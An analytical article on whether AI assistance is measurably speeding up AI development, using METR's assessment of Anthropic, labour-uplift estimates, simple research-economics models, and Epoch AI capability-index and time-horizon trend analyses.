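# Is AI Already Speeding Up AI Progress? The Evidence in Aggregate Trends

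## What would it mean for AI assistance to show in progress trends?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), people did all the work of improving it. Since about 2023, developers of large language models, which learn from text to write, program and answer questions, have handed a growing share of that work to the models. If an AI system designed and trained its own successor without human help, researchers would call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that delegating work to AI already speeds up the company's own development work.

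If that is right, models should be improving faster than they otherwise would, and the effect might show up in aggregate records of how capable each new model is, when it comes out, and how much computation it took. The strongest claim to have found such an effect is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to judge the claim largely from public information.

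### How developers build a frontier model, and where AI helps

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Work on one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a better selection of training text or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic. Researchers test the ideas, mostly on small models, and keep the few that still work as the models get larger. Next, in pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Finally, the company tests the model and releases it. Staff can often use a model well before the public can.

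AI now helps at several of these steps, most clearly in writing code. Before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write, run and correct programs by itself, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. To test how well AI can help with experiments, Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not carry over to real training runs.

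Help with interpreting results and choosing the next step is newer and weaker, and people still choose the goals. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's in 64% of cases. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

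These are a company's figures about itself, and they describe single tasks. The best known is that Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code per day. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that this doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). Pretraining also occupies the chips for weeks, whoever wrote the code. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. This is plainly true of a single benchmark score, but a long series of scores, combined with what is known about computing power, staff and training methods, may reveal somewhat more.

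### Fast, faster, and faster because of AI

People often conflate three claims: that AI progress is fast, that it is getting faster, and that it is getting faster because of AI.

The claim that progress is fast is only about how steep a trend is. One steep trend is the length of software tasks that models can complete, which METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that.

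Whether progress looks faster in one period than in another can depend on the scale. In the example just given, the first year added 86 minutes and the second added 630, about seven times as many. But the first year had about four and a half doublings and the second only three, which would be a slowdown. Analysts usually count doublings for this measure, because steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale and only an upward bend counts as acceleration. Three models from one company are far too few to establish a slowdown. Anthropic's own summary of the trend is that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four.

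Saying that AI has sped up progress means comparing what happened with what would have happened had nobody used AI in the work. METR treats this question separately from how fast progress is. It estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, adding that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It then judged that AI use probably accounts for a majority of today's acceleration, and that other causes likely played a large part in late 2025. In a response reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI makes the company's research faster but would not put a firm number on the gain.

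### The acceleration ratio and the progress multiplier

Two measures help distinguish a change in the pace of AI progress from the effect of AI assistance. The acceleration ratio is the current slope of a capability trend divided by its slope in an earlier period, whatever caused the change. The progress multiplier is the current rate of AI progress divided by what the rate would be without AI assistance. With enough data, an analyst can read the acceleration ratio off a chart, but not the progress multiplier, because nobody has ever observed the rate without AI assistance that it depends on.

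The table gives four invented cases. In each, a capability index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period, when AI gave no help.

| Invented case | Points a year now | Points a year now without AI | Acceleration ratio | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new training method arrives; AI gives no help | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A new training method arrives; AI gives some help | 20 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
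| Good ideas become scarce; AI makes up the loss | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Good ideas become scarce; AI makes up part of the loss | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the trend doubles for reasons unrelated to AI. In the third row, AI doubles the rate of progress, but the chart still shows a straight line. Someone who saw only the chart would misjudge AI's effect in both cases.

The observed slope at any time is the slope without AI multiplied by the progress multiplier at that time. The acceleration ratio is therefore the factor by which the multiplier has grown times the factor by which the slope without AI has changed. This means the choice of the earlier period matters. If AI already gave a multiplier of 1.25 in that period and now gives 2, with everything else unchanged, the trend is only 1.6 times as steep as before, and a reader who took the ratio for the multiplier would understate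 what AI contributes. Anthropic's safety policy takes account of this. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" compares the present pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and separately requires that the speedup be plausibly attributable to AI.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, uses "multiplier" more narrowly, to mean only the speedup in algorithmic progress. It assumes no growth in training compute, the computation used to train a model. This multiplier is larger than the multiplier for overall progress, because part of overall progress comes from buying more chips. Labour uplift, meaning how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it, is larger again. Redwood Research's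 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

### The missing comparison

No AI company can be compared with an identical one whose staff work without AI. The simplest substitute is to extend the old trend line and treat any rise above it as AI's effect. This assumes that progress would have kept its old slope without AI, and there is a good argument that it would not have. Each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last. According to Cotra, developers used to offset this by adding compute and hiring at a roughly constant exponential rate, which together kept the trend steady. When progress speeds up, the easy discoveries also run out sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. METR similarly reasoned that a marked acceleration at Anthropic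 would be surprising, since some other input would probably have to grow remarkably to produce it.

If a steady trend is compatible with a large AI effect, then no steady trend can count against one, and the claim can be tested only with independent evidence about the other inputs. If a company's compute and staff had stopped growing while its models kept improving at the same rate, the steady trend would be evidence that AI was helping. But since 2023, developers have spent far more on computation every year. Anyone who infers from a steady trend that AI has doubled the pace of progress must explain why, without AI, that pace would have halved while spending was growing.

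"Without AI" is also ambiguous, because developers use existing models to generate training material and to grade a new model's attempts in reinforcement learning. If those uses were removed too, some current training methods might not work at all. Estimates of labour uplift leave them out, since they cover only what staff get done with AI tools.

### The indicators

Five kinds of record could show whether AI is helping, and two of them measure what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. The second measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It works less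 well for the most capable models. Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Release dates show how often new models appear, but frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. A developer can release four small improvements instead of two large ones without making more progress overall.

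Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that lets a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement, and multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute, a common measure of the total effort behind a model. Because gains in algorithmic efficiency come from research, an effect of AI on research should appear in them early, if anyone could measure efficiency well.

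Finally, papers per researcher measures how much each AI researcher publishes. It is closely tied to the daily work that AI assists but only loosely tied to model capability, because a paper can be written quickly and still be useless.

### Date, size, place and rivals

A confounder changes at the same time as the suspected cause and also affects the result, so an observer may credit the cause with an effect it did not have. Trends in AI progress have many confounders. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before they answer. In the same few months, developers also let models use more computation while answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI does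 not claim to separate the effects of these changes from one another, let alone from any help AI tools gave researchers.

To test whether AI assistance caused an apparent speedup, we can ask whether the timing, size and location of the change match what AI assistance would produce, and whether another cause would predict the change equally well.

The easiest thing to check is when a speedup began. AI assistance cannot speed up work before people use it, and improved methods take time to reach a finished model. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend on its index to early 2024. That was about a year before Claude Code, and Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's merged code at the time, so coding agents cannot have caused the change.

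A speedup caused by AI assistance should be largest at the companies whose staff have the best internal models, and it should appear more in the products of research than in chip purchases. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. That makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, so a change in training methods would explain the pattern at least as well as AI-assisted research does.

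In an essay written soon after the release of Mythos Preview, Todd considered whether AI help was large enough to explain the model's jump on Anthropic's index, and what else might explain it. The model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. Todd thought a labour uplift of about 1.6 times was more realistic than the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey, and estimated that it would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace. On either figure, AI help was too small to explain the jump. Todd considered three other explanations. The jump could have been a fluke or some catching up by Anthropic. It could have come from an unusually large training run, as suggested by the model costing about five times as much to use. Or the model could have gained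 general skills at long tasks, which would make scores on such tasks climb ever faster. He found the fluke and the large training run most plausible but could rule nothing out.

A single model could not have settled which explanation was right, because the explanations differ mainly in what they predict for later models. If the apparent bend was a fluke, later models should fall back towards the old trend. If it came from a single oversized training run, progress should slow again, because such a run brings later gains forward and cannot be repeated at the same rate. Growing help from AI would keep the trend steep or make it steeper. By October 2026, METR had a year of Anthropic's scores from after the apparent bend. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that these included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen.

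## How large an effect on the trend should we expect?

AI's contribution will show up in a year of scores only if it changed the trend by more than the scores normally vary. Most analysts estimate the size of that change with a small model from the economics of research, which converts a labour uplift into a progress multiplier. They can also use it to calculate the labour uplift needed to produce a given speedup.

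### The model

The starting point is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

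Scores on a capability index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate equivalent to about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its logarithm is a sum, and progress on the index splits into a part from compute and a part from algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to compute. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that algorithms account for a little over 40%.

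Better algorithms come from research, which needs both people and experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas. A common formula for the pace of that research is:

g = k × L^α × E^(1−α) × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, E is experiment compute, A is the level of efficiency already reached, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much research depends on labour. If α is 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies g by about 1.41, while doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles it. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, the same research effort brings a smaller percentage gain each year. The L and E terms form a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to relate output to labour and capital.

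If AI multiplies research labour by u and changes nothing else, g immediately rises by a factor of u^α. Only the algorithmic share of progress, s, gets this boost, so:

progress multiplier = (1 − s) + s × u^α

### Forwards, from a labour uplift

The result depends on what u means. Greenblatt defines the relevant uplift as the factor by which a company would have to speed up its employees, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as in coding, for the speedup to be as valuable to it as its AI tools. Multiplying headcount by the same factor would help much less. Asking how much longer this week's work would take without AI can overstate the uplift, because staff with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

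In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Anthropic's staff survey had given a figure of 4. Kwa uses a second Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the exponent on code output is the share of working time spent coding. If researchers spent a quarter of their time coding and AI gave no help with the rest, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much research. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and 3 times as fast. Self-reports like these are probably too high. Todd notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

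An uplift of 1.6 is therefore a reasonable figure for early 2026. With equal exponents, algorithmic gains speed up by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26. Overall progress then speeds up by 13% if algorithms account for half of it, or by 18% if they account for two thirds. Epoch AI puts the ECI's growth since 2024 at about 15 points a year, so AI would add 2 to 2.6 points a year. This is close to Greenblatt's prediction for 2026, which the blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

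### The smallest effect a trend could reveal

Two points a year is a small signal. A model released three months after the boost began would sit about half a point above the old line. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7, its immediate predecessor. The scores can also be wrong. Todd heard that an outside estimate of Mythos Preview's ECI, about 161, was slightly too high because Anthropic had scaled its own index using the wrong version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. A two-point error of this kind would be as large as a year of AI's expected contribution.

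More models make a change in the trend easier to detect, but only slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases one model a month and that scores typically land two points above or below the trend line for reasons unrelated to AI's help. After a year, the standard error of the slope (the usual measure of its uncertainty) is about 2 points a year, as large as the effect. Statisticians usually want an effect of at least two standard errors, which here means 4 points a year, or a progress multiplier of about 1.27. With equal exponents, that requires a labour uplift of 2 to 2.4. After two years of monthly models, the standard error falls to 0.7, and a change of two points a year would start to be detectable.

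Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the old slope is known exactly. If analysts also had to estimate the old slope from a single year of data, the smallest change they could detect would rise to nearly 6 points a year. AI's help also arrived gradually, so there is no clean date at which to split the data. A real uplift of 1.6 could leave public scores looking like a straight line.

The size of the effect also depends on the index. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will speed up progress on narrow abilities, which computers can easily check, before broad ones. The trend in an index with many coding tasks could therefore steepen while the trend in an index with a wider mix of tasks hardly changed.

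### Backwards, from a doubling

An effect as large as the doubling that METR found is well above these limits, but we can work backwards to the labour uplift it would require. On Greenblatt's figures, a third of progress comes from training compute and does not speed up, so algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. With his labour exponent of 0.55, that requires a labour uplift of about 5.3.

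After METR published its assessment in November 2026, Cotra made a similar calculation with rounder numbers. She estimates that algorithmic gains would have to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the true speedup is uncertain and AI may not account for all of it. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about 4 to 9. However, if algorithmic gains came only twice as fast, overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast, and something other than AI would have to supply the rest of the doubling.

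Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which means AI's help must keep growing to sustain faster progress. She thinks the uplift may need to be about 10x after several months. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would speed up progress more than hiring ten times as many people.

The uplift must grow quickly to keep algorithmic gains at 2.5 times their old rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which corresponds to a β of 1. With that β, equal exponents, and experiment compute on its old path, the required uplift is about 6 on the first day, 14 after three months, 32 after six months, and 170 after a year.

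No one claims an uplift like that. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12, surprisingly close to her estimate of 10, but on these assumptions an uplift of 10 would let AI keep progress doubled for only about two months. So if progress at Anthropic has really been twice as fast for a year, then probably either AI did not cause all of the speedup from the start, experiment compute grew faster than before, or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as the history implies. The first explanation fits METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

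Cotra's calculation gives the uplift that must exist if the doubling is real and AI caused it, but it can't show that AI was the cause. Its agreement with staff reports is some support, but Anthropic's staff had also reported an uplift of 4 when Greenblatt thought 1.55 was more likely.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Both calculations treat the labour uplift as a fixed number. But better models give more uplift, which helps to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, ask how strong this loop is. Would AI progress keep accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing? They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs if:

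return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises. The economists set it to 1 because they take both to have grown about threefold a year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. A 15% increase in effort would in time make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add about one more ECI point, and the cycle would repeat.

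They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey would suggest, it rose about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so they judged the loop too weak to sustain itself. They also think the survey figure is very likely too high.

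A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. At 9%, each extra point adds a little over half a point, which adds a little over half of that, and so on. One point gained from outside the loop, say from a larger training run, would eventually grow to about 2.3 points. The economists' conclusion is therefore compatible with a doubling at Anthropic.

The verdict itself depends heavily on the numbers that go in:

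- Cunningham and colleagues count the fourfold uplift as four times the research effort, although labour is only one input. With equal exponents, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, and the return falls to about 4% per point.
- They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it.
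- The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be worth more. If the uplift really rose from 4 with Mythos Preview to 12 with Anthropic's later internal models, and those models are less than seven points better, the recent return would exceed 15%, even on the original assumptions.

The last comparison rests on two sets of self-reports that may be answers to different questions, so I would not call it a finding. But the economists expect the return to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them described the calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft.

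The loop could also weaken. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the easy ones. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. The evidence on the agents' gains comes from a single run. A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some steps of training. For example, if two steps cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling.

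### How much rests on the exponents

Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how they change both calculations if algorithms account for half to two thirds of progress.

| Labour exponent | Overall speedup from a labour uplift of 1.6 | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 to 1.10 | 21 to 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 to 1.18 | 6 to 9 |
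| 0.7 | 1.19 to 1.26 | 4 to 5 |

We should still expect AI's help in early 2026 to have been small, but the uplift needed to double progress changes a great deal. Anthropic had claimed it would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and understood that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would put the figure at about 8. But the model does give about 40 if the labour exponent is 0.3 and algorithms make up half of progress.

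We can use spending to choose between the exponents. A company that spends efficiently will divide its research budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests a labour exponent near 0.33. The estimate is from 2024, and companies may not spend efficiently when good researchers and chips are both scarce. Still, it suggests that equal exponents may give labour too much weight, and that a doubling would take more than Cotra's 4 to 9.

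The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that enough labour can make research go as fast as you like on the same chips. If research effort is instead the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, a shortage of either holds it back more. An uplift of 1.6 then makes algorithmic gains 1.23 times as fast, almost the same as before. But no amount of labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic gains or make overall progress more than 1.67 times as fast.

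There is little evidence on which form is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024, and in their baseline model labour replaces compute easily. But they warn that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the scale of frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog. However, AI can also effectively increase experiment compute by writing faster code, and the labour uplift does not include this gain.

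A last assumption is that a better algorithm is as good as more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues point to work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a burst of AI-assisted discoveries would raise scores only as fast as developers could enlarge those runs, and the bend in the trend would be later and smaller than the model predicts. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because runs were getting larger, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

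## Did measured capabilities begin to improve faster, and when?

On most measures, the best public models began to improve faster during 2024 and have kept up roughly that pace since. The evidence comes mainly from the ECI and METR's time horizon, which each combine many test results into one number per model. How they combine the results affects how much we can infer from a change in the trend.

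### From test results to one number

A single benchmark tracks progress only briefly. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, so it separates only the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which joins about 40 benchmarks into one scale for about 200 models. They assume that a single number, C, captures a model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The expected score is then:

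score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%.

Nobody observes C, D or a directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, as long as other models took both tests. Psychologists call this approach item response theory and use it for exams in which candidates answer different questions. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and zero has no special meaning.

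METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each AI agent that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It would complete two thirds of half-hour tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

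This curve has the same S shape as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, while the ECI infers it from the scores of the same AI models that it rates.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI analyzed the 17 ECI scores up to December 2025 that set a new record. It compared fitting one straight line through them with fitting two straight lines that meet, and tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

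A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, with odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favour on the stricter one. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line still scored better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion.

The acceleration is better established than its size or start date. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speedup, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for when it began. These intervals are wide because scores rose unevenly. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. Thirteen months after GPT-4, the record was only 127.3, but by December 2024 it was 142.3. Part of the acceleration is therefore the end of an unusually slow year, and measuring the old pace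 from GPT-4 onwards gives a much larger speedup than measuring it from 2022. However, the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

METR's time horizons show the same slow period. GPT-4 could complete tasks of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo could complete tasks of 6.6 minutes in April 2024. Two months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes. By Epoch AI's method, the trend sped up in October 2024 and was 40% faster afterward.

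METR's own doubling times suggest a larger change. On its original tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. METR did not re-measure the oldest models on the new tasks, so it can't compare growth rates between the two versions over the whole period. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month rate.

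Estimates of the doubling time can depend on a single model. OpenAI's o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024. From then on, the horizon doubled about every five months if the series Epoch AI used ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but in just under four months if it ends with Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon at the time ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

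### Which curve predicts the next model?

A trend can speed up in ways other than switching from one straight line to a steeper one. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested, on each of four measures, which of eight curves would have best predicted the results of models that had not yet come out.

| Measure | What it covers | Forecasts start from data up to | Did progress speed up? |
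|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, extended back to GPT-3.5 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several benchmarks, from competition problems to FrontierMath | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | One benchmark, in which models write code to classify data | January 2025 | No |

The simplest curve is a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another is a straight line that can bend once, at whatever date fits the data best. A third has separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which can differ in height and slope. The remaining five curve smoothly upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date.

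Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of models can change the trend. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by joining the records with sloping lines. The sloping version keeps a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

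The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how well they predicted scores over the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the data ran out. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, but it does well on this test only if it also predicts later scores. The researchers chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough data. They also removed observations to see whether a different curve would come out best, which is a rough check, not a formal statistical test.

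Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the three measures that sped up. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Epoch AI chose to test this candidate after noticing, in much the same data, that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. On any one measure, several of the smoothly rising curves also forecast well. The study is strong evidence that progress is faster than it was in 2023, but weak evidence on whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

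A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a bend in the trend. The null result is therefore weak, though WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that rewards a different kind of work from the others.

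### The public frontier since September 2024

If progress sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate, the record score should have followed a straight line from the first reasoning models into 2026. Epoch AI found that it had, in an update using data up to 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

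The record score rose at almost the same rate in two successive periods. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The trend looks less steady with a different start date. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose at about 18 points a year. But no public model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, and measuring to that date lowers the rate to about 13.5.

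A sudden doubling in the pace of improvement would probably have been noticed. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a single abrupt twofold speedup within two to three months, though a gradual one would take longer to detect. If the public frontier had doubled its pace at the start of 2026, the best model would have scored about 174 points by September. Epoch AI's trend line predicted about 165 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 162 to 171, and the actual record was 162.5.

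These scores also help to date the bend. Epoch AI's first analysis required its two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in scores when reasoning models arrived in September 2024 could have made the bend appear earlier, closer to April. But non-reasoning models had already begun to improve faster. Their highest score rose 10 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, compared with 1.4 points in the thirteen months before April 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are both above Epoch AI's straight trend line for non-reasoning models, and the models of early 2024 are below it, as they would be if that trend were bending upwards. This puts the start of the faster progress in spring or summer 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

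One company can speed up while the frontier advances steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, but Anthropic held the record by June 2026, so its public models had improved faster than the frontier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, so this speedup would be in addition to the one in 2024. Zvi thinks one could still argue from public models alone that progress had continued at its old rate apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

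### Why time horizons became unreadable in 2026

METR's time horizon should have provided a second check on progress in 2026, but METR had too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview precisely. A precise estimate requires many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken people eight hours or less.

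Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, the longest available, and its odds of success again halve each time task length doubles. If it completes six, its estimated horizon is 24 hours. Completing seven would raise the estimate to 37 hours and completing eight to 64 hours, so one lucky success would raise it by more than half.

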